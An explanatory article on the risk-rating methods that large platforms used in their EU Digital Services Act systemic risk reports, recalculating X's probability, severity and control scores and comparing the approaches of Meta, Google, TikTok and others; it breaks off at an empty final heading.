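# Likelihood, severity and residual risk ratings in platform risk reports under the EU Digital Services Act

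## What are these risk ratings, and why did platforms produce them?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted it in October 2022. Many of its rules apply to services of every size, but a stricter set applies only to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, designates these services, and the stricter rules apply to each one from four months after it is notified. The Commission's first list, published in its press release *Digital Services Act* (2023) on 25 April, named 19 services, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Wikipedia and Google Search. The list has since grown, and according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT (as a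 search engine), Roblox and Reddit in August 2026.

The designated services (called platforms here, though they include search engines) must assess every year what harm they may do to society and publish the results. Most of them did this with scores. For each harm on its list, a company judged how likely and how severe the harm was, combined the two into one rating, then accounted for its safeguards and reported a second rating for the risk that remained. Most of these final ratings were low or medium. Each company rated its own service and chose the form of its ratings.

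### What the Act requires

Article 34 obliges platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from the design of their service, from the way it functions or from the use people make of it. The article never defines "systemic risk". It lists four groups instead:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
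- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

Platforms must consider how their recommender systems (the software that picks what a user sees), content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices affect each risk. They must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service, for example through fake accounts. They must carry out a new assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

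Article 34 mentions severity and probability only once, in requiring the assessment to be "proportionate to the systemic risks, taking into consideration their severity and probability". On a plain reading, this means a platform should examine severe and probable harms more closely than slight and unlikely ones. The platform must consider both severity and probability, but it doesn't have to express either as a number.

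Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, and they explain the articles' purpose and guide interpretation but create no duties. Under recital 79, platforms should consider severity and probability when they determine how significant a negative effect is. They could look, for example, at whether the effect may reach many people, whether it may be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation. The examples do not include how bad the harm is for a single person, although most people would presumably consider that first.

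Neither the Act nor the Commission prescribed a scale, a formula for combining the scores or an acceptable level of risk, although the Act sets exact figures for other matters, such as the threshold of 45 million users and the three years for which platforms must keep the documents behind an assessment. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), a review of the first reports, found little uniformity among them. It noted that there was no formal guidance and that each platform and auditor had largely taken its own approach. The Commission has issued guidelines on particular subjects, such as elections and the protection of minors, but Article 35 provides for guidelines only on the measures platforms take against specific risks, not on how to score them.

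An acceptable level of risk would have been hard to define in any case. Broughton Micova and Calef (2023), in *Elements for Effective Systemic Risk Assessment under the DSA*, traced the term "systemic risk" to financial regulation, where the worry is that one firm's collapse spreads to others and then to the wider economy. Financial regulators have a calculable benchmark for failure, such as a bank's capital falling below a threshold, but nobody has set a comparable threshold for civic discourse, one of the DSA's risk areas. For many of these areas, Broughton Micova and Calef found no agreement in the EU on what a good condition would be and no clear picture of failure.

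Opinions differ on whether the openness was a mistake. Liberties and EPD, two civil society organisations, accepted that the lack of predefined guidelines may have brought up issues that a rigid template would have missed, but argued that the Commission now knew enough to set a common structure and make the reports comparable. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports critics' view that an open list is flexible but exposes the meaning of "systemic risk" to political pressure and to negotiation by the platforms. The two positions are compatible, since openness made sense for a first attempt but the case for it weakens with each year of reports.

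### The scoring, with an invented example

Take an imaginary online marketplace and one harm, the sale of counterfeit medicines. The company scores probability from 1 (rare) to 4 (almost certain) and severity from 1 (minor) to 4 (extreme). Its staff begin by picturing the marketplace with no safeguards at all. Fake pills would probably turn up, so probability gets a 3; some buyers could die, so severity gets a 4. To turn the pair of scores into one rating, the staff use a **risk matrix**, a grid with a cell for every possible pair:

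| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability 4** | medium | high | critical | critical |
| **Probability 3** | low | medium | high | critical |
| **Probability 2** | low | low | medium | high |
| **Probability 1** | low | low | low | medium |

The **inherent risk**, meaning the risk without safeguards, is "critical". This rating describes a hypothetical service, since nobody has observed the marketplace operate without them.

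The staff then assess the **controls**, the safeguards already in place, which the Act calls mitigation measures. The marketplace checks sellers' identities, runs software that flags suspicious listings and employs reviewers. The staff grade these controls "strong", and this grade is the **control strength**. Under the company's own rule, strong controls take two points off the probability, moderate controls one and weak controls none, so the probability drops to 1. Severity stays at 4 because a fake pill that slips through is as dangerous as before. The matrix now gives "medium", which is the **residual risk**, the risk that the staff judge to remain. If they had graded the controls "moderate", the residual risk would have been "high". The company may then assign the result to a **risk tier**, a priority group that determines how soon managers must deal with it.

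The scores from 1 to 4 form an **ordinal scale**, which ranks risks without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but it is not twice as bad, and the letters A to D would give the same information. **Prevalence** is a measured share. If the marketplace checks a random sample of its medicine listings and finds 3 fakes in every 10,000, then 6 in 10,000 would be twice as many. A probability score of 3 may be based on such a measurement or on a discussion in a meeting.

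The two-step calculation of inherent and then residual risk does not come from Articles 34 and 35, which use neither term. Article 34 treats content moderation and the enforcement of terms of service as factors that influence a risk, so a platform could just as well assess its service once, as it runs with those measures in place.

### Where the vocabulary came from

The rating method comes mainly from corporate risk management. Companies have long listed threats to their own business, such as fraud, lawsuits or the loss of a supplier, rated each one before and after controls, and shown their boards the results on a coloured grid. Compliance departments and auditors already knew the method when the DSA arrived. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Act, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert,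 2025). Albert saw the habits of financial auditing throughout that first cycle. Under the DSA, however, the losses to be rated are those of users and the public rather than the company. A platform that keeps its old severity scale unchanged may end up rating the damage to its own reputation instead of the harm to people.

The usual tests of severity have another source, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company judges the severity of its impact on people by its gravity, the number of people affected, and its remediability (how far the harm can be put right). Recital 79 lists tests similar to the second and third. X (2023) named the principles among the frameworks behind its method.

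The principles' rule for setting priorities fits a risk matrix badly. Under that rule, a company that cannot address every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. In the marketplace's grid, a rare but fatal harm and a near-certain nuisance both get a "medium" rating.

The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an association of technology companies formed in 2021, has a framework for grading controls in a similar way. The framework sets out good practice for dealing with harmful content and conduct, and companies can use it to grade the maturity of their own practices on five levels, from "ad hoc" to "optimized". These grades reflect how well a practice is organised. A review team with written procedures, training and regular evaluation can earn a high grade even if it catches few of the fake pills, so a maturity grade is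 at best indirect evidence that a control lowers a risk.

### The yearly cycle

Each year's assessment is audited before the public sees it. Article 37 requires a platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, in which the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on the platform's compliance with its duties under the Act. If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor also recommends changes, and the platform has a month to set out what it will do about them or justify doing nothing. Article 42 then requires the platform to publish the results of its risk assessment, its mitigation measures and the audit documents within three months of receiving the audit report. The platform may remove confidential or sensitive passages from the public version, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full text.

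Platforms publish their risk reports only after the audit, so the reports are out of date when the public first reads them. Platforms in the first group made their first assessments in the summer of 2023, and X's described its service as it stood around 31 July. None of these assessments were published until the end of 2024. Albert (2024), in *DSA risk assessment reports*, counted 19 services that published between 22 November and 4 December, when most of their reports were more than a year old.

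Counts of the rounds vary because that first release mixed assessment years. Some platforms published their 2024 assessment, some only the one from 2023, and a few both, as Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, and Albert noted. Most platforms released their 2025 reports late in 2025, so by the start of 2026 there had been two publication seasons but three years of assessments. What to Fix's March 2026 review, *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation*, counted by assessment year and called the newest reports "Year 3". The 2026 reports were still coming out when Scott and Jahangir (2026) surveyed them on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Services that the Commission designated later, such as Temu and Pornhub, started later.

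### What a rating is for

Article 35 requires platforms to put in place "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures tailored to the specific risks they identified under Article 34. These measures can include redesigning the interface, handling complaints faster, changing the recommender system or checking users' ages. The risk ratings give platforms a basis for deciding what is proportionate. A "high" residual risk is a reason to do more, while a "low" one supports the conclusion that existing safeguards are enough. Because platforms rate their own risks, a platform that reaches the latter conclusion for every harm it lists commits itself to little new work.

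An exaggerated rating can do harm too, because a platform that overrates the danger of some kind of speech may remove a good deal of lawful speech. Recital 86 says platforms should avoid unnecessary restrictions on the use of their services and give particular weight to freedom of expression.

A platform's final risk rating, whether "low" or "high", does not legally determine whether it has complied with Article 35. The Commission decides whether the platform's measures were adequate, and it can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Anyone judging a rating, including the Commission, has to know what each score meant, how the company combined the scores, and how much it lowered the rating to account for its controls.

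## How did X turn probability, severity and controls into a rating?

X, formerly Twitter, published both its risk ratings and the scores behind them. Its *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023), named after the subsidiary that ran the service in the EU, contains the scales, the weights, both risk matrices and the inputs for all 15 harms it assessed. Readers can therefore redo the calculations, and the results follow from X's rules for every harm except child sexual abuse material.

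X multiplied probability by severity and assigned the product to a group numbered from 1 to 5. It then multiplied the group number by a grade for its controls and looked up the result in a table of five ratings from "negligible" to "critical". The invented marketplace instead accounted for its controls by lowering the probability score.

### Probability

X scored probability by how soon it expected a harm to occur:

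| Score | Label | Expected occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | very unlikely | may occur within a year |
| 2 | unlikely | may occur within six months |
| 3 | possible | may occur within a month |
| 4 | likely | likely within two weeks; has occurred on X regularly |
| 5 | almost certain | within days; occurs on X every day |

X explained that its probability scale uses short time spans because users create thousands of posts every second. An event that happens once a year therefore counts as "very unlikely". A harm that occurs once a day gets the top score of 5, as does one that occurs every second. Users create roughly 500 million posts a day, so many kinds of abuse occur daily, and X gave seven of its 15 harms a 5 and none a 1 or a 2.

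Some of X's probability scores are easy to trace. X gave public security a 4 because it estimated that incidents could occur in the EU as often as weekly, based on how often events had triggered its internal searches for violating posts. The 3 for the protection of minors, which means "may occur within a month", is harder to follow. The risks X listed include minors lying about their age, being bullied and seeing shocking content. X estimated that about 2 percent of its EU users were minors, which comes to around a million people, and it is hard to believe that none of these things happened on a typical day. A probability of 5 would have raised the final rating from low to medium.

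### Severity

For severity, X scored each of the three tests from the UN Guiding Principles from 1 to 5. Under gravity (X's word is "scope"), physical and psychological harm count most. The number of people affected ("scale") runs from a negligible number to most users. For remediability, a 5 means that the harm cannot be undone at all. X weighted the three at 50, 40 and 10 percent:

severity = 0.5 × gravity + 0.4 × number affected + 0.1 × remediability

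For the protection of personal data, X scored gravity 4, number affected 3 and remediability 3. The sum is 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 3.5, and the severity in the report is 4. X gave no rounding rule, but rounding to the nearest whole number, with halves going up, reproduces the severity it used for every harm. (For human dignity and non-discrimination, the main text has a severity of 4 where the annex has "moderate", which is 3. The three inputs and the later steps all fit a 3, so the 4 looks like a misprint.)

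Irreversibility counts for very little under these weights, since a harm that nobody can repair scores only 0.4 of a point higher than one that X can fully repair. The number of people affected matters much more. A harm of the highest gravity that affects a negligible number of people and cannot be remedied has a severity of 2.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 3.4, which rounds to 3, "moderate". X cited the UN Guiding Principles for giving gravity the largest weight and described remediability as an added component rather than a central one. But a weight of 10 percent does little to serve the principles' rule about harms that delay would make impossible to remedy.

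### Inherent risk and the crisis exception

Probability times severity gives a product between 1 and 25. X sorted the products into five bands and gave each band a number from 1 to 5, so that inherent risk would be on the same range as the grades for controls:

| Product | Rating | Number used in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | critical | 5 |
| 15 to 19 | high | 4 |
| 10 to 14 | medium | 3 |
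| 5 to 9 | low | 2 |
| 1 to 4 | negligible | 1 |

The regrouping discards some detail. The product was 25 for terrorist content and 20 for the sale of illegal goods and services, but both went into the next step as a 5.

X made one exception to multiplying probability by severity. It gave any harm of severity 5 an inherent risk of at least "high". X reasoned that a crisis with real-world consequences combines very high severity with very low probability, and that nobody can foresee what the crisis will be or when it will come. Multiplication alone would give a "very unlikely" event of severity 5 a score of 5 (low) and an "unlikely" one a score of 10 (medium), but X rated both "high".

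The exception changed none of the 15 ratings, because only terrorist content and child sexual abuse material had a severity of 5, and both also had a probability of 5. It also applies only to inherent risk. A crisis that X raises to "high" presumably enters the next step as a 4, like any other high risk. If X then grades the relevant controls "managed" (a 2), the result is 8, or "low". Yet X wrote that such events might require its teams to act as they would for a high or critical risk.

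### Controls and residual risk

The grades for controls run in the opposite direction from what one might expect, with 1 as the best:

| Grade | Label | What the controls are like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | optimised | comprehensive, with a policy, training and regular testing behind them |
| 2 | managed | documented and regularly managed, with a set process for using feedback |
| 3 | defined | documented, formalised and repeatable |
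| 4 | ad hoc | no standard process |
| 5 | weak | incomplete, informal and inconsistent |

X wrote that the scale takes account of effectiveness, but only one of its five levels, "optimised", requires controls to work effectively. The descriptions of the other four cover how orderly the work is, much like the maturity grades of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, whose framework X named among its sources.

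Inherent risk, as a number from 1 to 5, times the control grade gives the residual risk. X read the result off the same bands as before, so that 15 is again "high" and 8 is again "low". Three of the ratings in full:

| | Terrorist content | Personal data | Child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Severity | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Product | 25, critical | 16, high | 25, critical |
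| Regrouped | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Control grade | 3, defined | 2, managed | 2.5, "defined" |
| Residual risk | 15, high | 8, low | 12.5, medium |

Terrorist content scored 15, the lowest number in the "high" band. X attributed the remaining risk partly to extremist groups using coded language, altering images to get past automated detection, and learning from suspensions which keywords to avoid. It called its controls against illegal content robust and proactive but graded those for terrorist content "defined", the middle of the scale. A grade of "managed" would have lowered the rating to medium.

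X rated the inherent risk to personal data as high and the residual risk as low. The controls it graded as "managed" included privacy reviews of new systems, staff training and tools that let users decide what others can see about them. In the same assessment, X listed areas where it still had to improve, including its data management practices and ensuring that new systems process personal data lawfully. If X had graded its controls one level worse, as "defined", the residual risk would have been 12, or medium. The final rating therefore depended on a judgement about how well X organised its privacy work, and the report gives outsiders little evidence to check that judgement.

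### Child sexual abuse material and elections

In the annex that lists all the results, child sexual abuse material has the same entries as terrorist content: "almost certain", "very high severity", "critical risk" and "defined". But the resulting rating is high for terrorist content and medium for child sexual abuse material. The word "defined" has an asterisk here, but the annex has no matching note.

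The missing number is in the main text, where X scored its controls for child sexual abuse material at 2.5, still with the label "defined". That gives 5 × 2.5 = 12.5, which is medium. But the scale has no half grades, no other harm received one, and "defined" means 3 everywhere else in the report. A score of 3 would have made child sexual abuse material the report's third high residual risk. X gave no reason for the half point, either in its assessment of this harm or in its general discussion of illegal content.

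X may have left its own scale because it thought these controls were better than "defined" but not quite "managed". It matched uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, had specialised staff review every user report of such material, and reported cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house. But X admitted that its automated systems could occasionally miss violations, as a Stanford report had highlighted, and that it detected such material only reactively in Spaces, its live audio rooms. These facts would support either grade. For a harm this serious, a reader could expect at least a sentence on why X departed from its scale.

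X gave child sexual abuse material a gravity score of 4, lower than the 5 it gave to the sale of illegal goods and services. But in its summary of illegal content, X described the gravity of this material as very high, which is a 5 on its scale. Using 5 instead of 4 would not have changed the rating, because the severity rounds to 5 either way.

A discrepancy in the rating for elections and civic discourse could have mattered more. With European Parliament elections due in 2024, X wrote that this risk was "almost certain" to materialise, its phrase for a probability of 5, but it used a score of 4, "likely". With severity at 4 and controls at "ad hoc", the residual risk came to 4 × 4 = 16, or high. A probability of 5 would have made the inherent risk critical and the residual risk 5 × 4 = 20, the only critical residual risk in the report. The two passages conflict under X's own scale, though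 whoever wrote the summary may have been using "almost certain" loosely.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2024) keeps the central formula, inherent risk times control strength. It gives the ratings for each harm in words rather than numbers, so readers need the 2023 scales to convert them and follow the arithmetic. The main changes were to the evidence for the scores, the number of assessments and how X used the results.

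X now estimated probability from the suspensions, removals and visibility restrictions it had imposed under the relevant rules between October 2023 and June 2024. Some of these totals were estimates, because X had not retained all the data on restricted posts. It estimated the number of people affected from the share of user reports that concerned each harm, and it now took more account of vulnerable groups when assessing gravity. X conceded that user reports were an imperfect measure, since users may report some violations more readily than others. Enforcement data has a similar weakness, because the count depends partly on how hard X looks for violations. The public version also omits most of the figures, so readers can see what kind of data X used for a score but rarely the numbers themselves.

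Hate speech accounted for a large share of user reports in the new evidence, so X raised its severity from moderate to high and its inherent risk from high to critical. X also upgraded its rating of the controls from "defined" to "managed", and the residual risk stayed at medium. If the 2023 numbers still applied, the residual score fell from 12 to 10. X cautioned that the new inherent ratings reflected a change in method and did not mean that one risk had grown relative to another on the platform.

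X's rating for child sexual abuse material fell from medium to low. X reported that no incident or outside circumstance had changed the risk profile, so the fall must come from the scoring and from X's view of its controls. Users had filed few reports about such material, and X lowered its score for the number of people affected from 5 to "moderate". The old score was hard to defend because it meant that the material affected most users. But user reports are a weak measure of this harm in particular, because people who seek out abuse images have little reason to report them, and much of the exchange may happen where no one else is looking. The lower score reduced severity from very high to high. X put the probability between likely and almost certain, rated the inherent risk "high" (4), and graded the controls "managed" (2), which gives 4 × 2 = 8.

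The result would have been 10, or medium, if X had scored severity at 5, used the upper end of its own probability range, or kept its controls score at 2.5. X did report some new controls, such as an internal list of image fingerprints that lets it remove newly discovered material without waiting for other organisations to circulate it. These may well justify a better grade for controls. Even so, the low rating is hard to reconcile with X's 2023 definitions, under which a low residual risk means slight harm to few people that can probably be reversed. In the 2024 assessment, X described the harm to children as very grave and impossible to remedy.

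X also cut the number of assessments from 15 to 13 by merging overlapping ones. It combined respect for private and family life with gender-based violence, and the sale of illegal goods and services with consumer protection. In 2023, illegal goods had a residual risk of 10 (medium) and consumer protection had 6 (low). The merged assessment was rated low. X correctly presented this as a marginal increase for consumer protection, but illegal goods, which no longer had a separate rating, dropped from medium to low.

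For elections, X kept the inherent risk at high but raised the rating of its controls from "ad hoc" to "defined", which lowered the residual risk from high to medium. It credited written plans for each election, reviews afterwards, and a Civic Integrity policy against voter intimidation, voter suppression and misleading instructions on how to vote. X had announced in 2023 that under this policy it would no longer judge whether disputed claims about elections were true, citing free speech. Yet in its risk report, X defined the election risk as the spread of misleading or deceptive content. The policy may have made enforcement more orderly, which is what the control ratings describe, while leaving more of that content in place. Part of the upgrade also seems to have been based on measures that X had only planned, since it wrote that robust quality assurance "will be implemented".

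The 2024 report introduced three tiers of residual risk, with critical and high risks in Tier 1, medium risks in Tier 2, and low and negligible risks in Tier 3. Terrorist content was the only harm in Tier 1. Hate speech, elections, public security and gender-based violence were in Tier 2, and child sexual abuse material was in Tier 3 along with copyright infringement. X said it would continue to monitor and mitigate Tier 3 risks but would tackle the highest risks first. A difference of half a point or a single grade in the scoring could therefore now determine a harm's priority. The public version omits the further measures X was considering for illegal content, so it is impossible to tell from it how much difference that priority made.

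X (2025) used the same method, 13 assessments and tiers as in 2024. X reported no change in the inherent or residual risk of any harm under illegal content or fundamental rights. Terrorist content was still high and in Tier 1, and child sexual abuse material was still low and in Tier 3, although X noted that new AI models might make it easier to produce. Child sexual exploitation was nevertheless one of the two categories with the most removals and suspensions, excluding spam and fake accounts. X still rated the number of people affected as "moderate" because it again judged this by user reports.

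X also kept the grade for its terrorist content controls at "defined", even though it had begun using automated tools against violent and hateful groups during the year. In both 2024 and 2025, X supported the grade by stating that quality assurance frameworks "are being implemented".

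## How did Meta, Google, TikTok and other platforms score their risks?

In *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, Bernard (2024) compared the first published reports for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X, and found that X revealed more of its scores than the others and better explained where they came from. All the companies judged risks by severity and probability, but they differed in what they counted as a risk, whether they rated it before accounting for safeguards, and how much of the result they published.

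### Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, organised its assessment into three levels. The top level had eight systemic risk areas, seven from Article 34 and an eighth, "deceptive and misleading", that Meta added. The second level had 19 "problem areas", most of which match one or a few of Meta's Community Standards, the rules on what users may post. Meta identified 122 separate risks within the problem areas. Staff from many parts of the company helped give each risk an inherent rating and a residual rating.

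Readers can compare Facebook's and Instagram's ratings only for the 19 problem areas. Each area covers six or seven individual risks on average, so its rating depends on how the company combines them. If an area contains five low risks and one high one, a company that uses the highest rating will call the area "high", while a company that takes an average will probably call it "low". Using the highest rating makes sense for a list of problems that need attention, and averaging gives a fairer picture of the area as a whole. To interpret an area's rating, readers need to know which method the company used.

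Meta's starting point also limits what its ratings cover. It wrote that risks can arise when users share content or behave in ways that break its policies. Bernard found that Meta mentioned its product design mostly where it made abuse by other people worse. Excessive use, lost sleep, beauty filters and users comparing themselves with others were missing or barely mentioned. The Knight-Georgetown Institute similarly argued that Meta treated physical and mental well-being as a theme across several risk areas but did not seriously consider how its own features might encourage harmful use. A low rating under this method would therefore mean that little forbidden content gets through, and would not account for teenagers losing sleep while scrolling through permitted videos.

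Bernard suspected that dividing the risks according to existing policies biased the assessment towards concluding that Meta was already dealing with them. He added that Meta's choice was unsurprising, given how little guidance the Commission had provided. The approach also has a practical advantage, since a company has staff, rules and data for each of its policy areas and can score those more easily than a diffuse effect on society.

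The reports for Facebook and Instagram are almost word-for-word identical, and their ratings differ in only 3 of the 19 problem areas. Bernard inferred from these three differences that Meta had done separate calculations for the two services, but he argued that Instagram's users, focus on creators and privacy norms should have produced a noticeably different set of risks. Some of the overlap is easy to explain, because the two services share their policies and most of their safeguards, and a coarse scale can give quite different risks the same rating. On X's scale, for example, products of 10 and 14 are both "medium". Still, a residual rating should ideally reflect some differences between the services. For example, Meta reported that legal restrictions kept it from using its detection software to search Facebook groups for content about suicide and self-injury, and Instagram has no such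 groups.

According to Chapman and Steinberg's *Measuring Risk* (2026), Meta's 2025 reports still have eight risk areas but now have 22 problem areas. Meta also organises its internal teams around these problem areas. Chapman and Steinberg thought the arrangement fitted the company's structure but did not clearly connect product design to the risks. The arrangement also makes the years harder to compare, because a change in the number of "medium" areas could come from how Meta drew the boundaries rather than from a change in risk.

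### Google

Google covered its search engine, YouTube, Maps, the Play app store and its shopping service in a single report, but assessed each service separately. In 2023 it drew up 40 "risk statements", each describing a harm that a service could cause. Three applied only to the app store. Twenty-seven concerned fundamental rights, and almost half were about the design and functioning of the services rather than rule-breaking by users. Google's scope was therefore much broader than Meta's. The accounting firm KPMG and BSR, an organisation that specialises in human rights assessments, contributed to the method.

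Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2024* (2025) describes how the company rates each risk statement. Google first estimates how severe the effects could be and how probable or frequent they are, which together give the inherent risk. It then assesses its "preparedness" by reviewing the features, policies, enforcement practices and other measures that address the risk. The result is the residual risk.

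Google considers how far its measures reduce both the probability and the impact of a harm. In the invented marketplace, controls could lower only the probability. Google's approach is more realistic in this respect, because a fraudulent advertisement removed within an hour has fewer victims than one that stays up for a week.

Preparedness is a looser idea than effectiveness, however. In 2023, Google took into account design decisions, policies, processes, metrics and formal controls, as well as further efforts such as taking part in industry initiatives against a risk. Joining an anti-scam alliance may well help, for instance if members warn each other about new tricks, but its effect on how many scams people see on YouTube is indirect and hard to measure.

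In its 2023 report, Google called the assessment of inherent risk "theoretical, imprecise, and abstract", because it had long been working to mitigate all the risks in question. In its 2024 report, it said more mildly that inherent risk does not reflect the actual risk, because Google launches its services with safeguards in place. The same objection applies to Meta and X, which also rated their services as if they had no controls. The imprecision also affects Google's residual risk ratings, because Google derives them by adjusting the inherent risk for its preparedness.

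Readers of the 2023 report could not follow that adjustment, because Google published no table of inherent and residual ratings. For YouTube, Bernard found only scattered descriptions, such as a "significant inherent risk" that became a "much lower residual risk", and sometimes Google described only one of the two. The public learned almost nothing about the results for the many risks that Google did not discuss in the text. Even Google's auditor, which had access to internal documents, asked for better records of the reasoning behind the scores.

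Google has kept the method since then, with 42 risk statements in both 2024 and 2025. In its 2024 report, Google said that residual risk was lower than in 2023 for some risks. Without the scores, readers cannot tell whether a risk fell from high to medium or moved slightly within the same rating. In both 2024 and 2025, Google described its reporting of the results as "a discussion of the most important inherent and residual risks", which lets Google decide which risks are important.

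In 2024, Google used the results to identify where it should add or improve safeguards. The summary of the method in its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) instead describes this step as compiling the most relevant measures identified during the assessment. Taken literally, this means the ratings no longer lead to a decision about what to do next. The change may only be in the wording, because Google also promises in the 2025 report to improve each service's safeguards.

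### TikTok

TikTok scored only residual risk. It judged the severity and probability of each risk with its safeguards in place, then assigned the risk to a tier. It took its list of risks almost directly from the wording of Article 34, splitting only illegal content into several risks, and explained its method in a one-page annex.

TikTok's method has a clear advantage over those of Meta, Google and X, because nobody has to imagine the platform without moderation. But readers can't see how much credit TikTok gave its safeguards. A "moderate" rating could describe a mild problem that TikTok does little about or a serious one that it controls well, and these would call for different responses. If the controls failed, for instance because TikTok dismissed half of its reviewers, the serious problem would grow far more, and readers could not have foreseen this from the rating.

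TikTok argued that its For You feed, the stream of recommended videos that most people watch, lowered several risks. Some videos that are allowed on TikTok are not eligible for the feed, and a video that reaches a certain number of views goes to a human reviewer before it spreads further. In TikTok's view, extreme content also usually lacks the broad appeal it would need for the feed to amplify it heavily. The eligibility rules and reviews are controls, but the argument about appeal is a claim about what viewers like, and TikTok combined them in a single judgement. A platform that rated inherent risk first would have had to separate them, so a sceptical reader could have accepted the controls and questioned the claim.

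The wording of TikTok's severity scores also makes them hard to interpret. Its scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Bernard found that TikTok rated some risks "moderate", which is on the scale, and fundamental rights "low to moderate", which covers two levels. TikTok described all the others as a "material risk", a term that is not on the scale. In ordinary business language, a material risk is one large enough to matter, which rules out "very low" but could fit a moderate risk as well as a very high one.

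TikTok rated probability on a scale from "very unlikely" to "highly likely", but often applied the ratings to different events. It rated it "unlikely" in one entry that content would spread widely, and "possible" in another that some content would remain. Both ratings can be true of the same harm, because it is easier for a few videos to slip through than for many people to see them. The ratings therefore do not show which risk is greater. To be consistent, the scores would have to refer to the same kind of event every time.

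Fundamental rights received the least analysis. TikTok listed nearly all the rights that Article 34 mentions but treated them as one risk, writing that it could not analyse each in detail. Google had 27 statements for the same part of the Act. The problem remained in 2025. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) found that TikTok rated the residual risk to fundamental rights "Medium" in its latest report without showing the assessment behind it. That rating covers privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and other rights, although a measure that protects one right can harm another. For example, stricter moderation may reduce abuse of a minority but also remove some of that minority's own posts.

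TikTok's 2025 report broadened the range of risks. Chapman and Steinberg describe four categories (illegal content, youth safety and online engagement, misinformation and civic integrity, and fundamental rights), each with several subcategories. The youth category includes how people use the product, and TikTok treats its recommender system as a factor in all four. In 2023, risks from the design of the service were almost entirely absent.

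### Snapchat, LinkedIn and Wikipedia

Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, publishes the methodology of its yearly risk assessments with the results, according to its *European Union* web page. Albert counted more than 200 pages in the first report, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute noted that Snap spent seven of them on physical and mental well-being and wrote mainly about harmful content. Snap did not consider how disappearing messages, the map that shows friends' locations, or the Quick Add feature, which can suggest adults to minors as contacts, might contribute to the harm. As with Meta, these omissions limit what any well-being rating covers.

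Sullivan (2025) reports in *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement* that LinkedIn judged severity using a model borrowed from environmental impact assessment, the procedure for predicting how a project such as a new road will affect its surroundings. LinkedIn based its severity ratings partly on which systems a risk would affect: geographic, political, security, environmental, societal or well-being. Sullivan, who heads the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, credited LinkedIn with being one of the few platforms to grapple openly with the word "systemic", but reserved judgement on how useful the model would be.

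LinkedIn asks about effects on systems such as politics and security, whereas X's three tests of severity concern the people harmed. A fraudulent job offer that costs a few hundred people their savings seriously harms each of them but hardly affects politics or security. A false rumour about a border closure might do little lasting damage to any one person and still affect several of the systems LinkedIn asks about. Both platforms use the term "severity", but their methods could easily rank these two harms in opposite orders.

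A platform can influence its results by choosing which risks to score. Wikipedia left out the risk it regarded as its biggest, that a whole country might block access to the encyclopedia. According to Sullivan, it did so because it did not consider this a systemic risk in the EU at present, or clearly linked to the way the site works. That is a sensible reading of the Act, which concerns harm that stems from a service rather than harm done to it. But it means that the top risk in Wikipedia's report may not be the one that the people who run the site consider most serious.

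Google's report is unusual in applying one method to different kinds of service. In 2024, Google found that the type of service was a primary factor in determining the greatest inherent risks. Its chapter on the shopping service deals largely with illegal products, dishonest merchants and unfair commercial practices, while those on Maps, the app store and YouTube also discuss civic discourse. Even within one company, a general statement such as "our residual risks are low" combines services that differ greatly in the harm they could do.

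### The methods side by side

The table covers the first published reports, which date from 2023 for Google, TikTok and X. At first, Meta published only its 2024 report, as Sullivan noted.

| | Risks scored | Scale | How controls enter | Inherent risk scored? | Individual scores published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facebook and Instagram** | 122, in 19 problem areas | numerical | the residual rating takes existing controls into account | yes | ratings for the 19 problem areas |
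| **Google's services** | up to 40 for each service | severity and probability, with results described in words | a judgement of "preparedness" turns inherent into residual risk | yes | no |
| **TikTok** | those named in Article 34, with illegal content divided further | worded, from "very low" to "very high" severity and "very unlikely" to "highly likely" | staff take them into account before scoring | no | a tier for each risk; severity and probability not always in the terms of the scale |
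| **X** | 15 | 1 to 5 | inherent risk, regrouped, times a control grade | yes | yes |

Readers cannot judge how thorough a platform was by the number of risks it listed. Google's 40 came partly from splitting fundamental rights into 27 statements, and Meta's 122 all belong to a framework built around its own policies. The totals also distort any summary of the results. A platform that divides one troublesome area into ten low risks and one high risk can report that most of its risks are low, even if it has the same problems as a platform that gives the whole area a single high rating.

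### Election disinformation on five platforms

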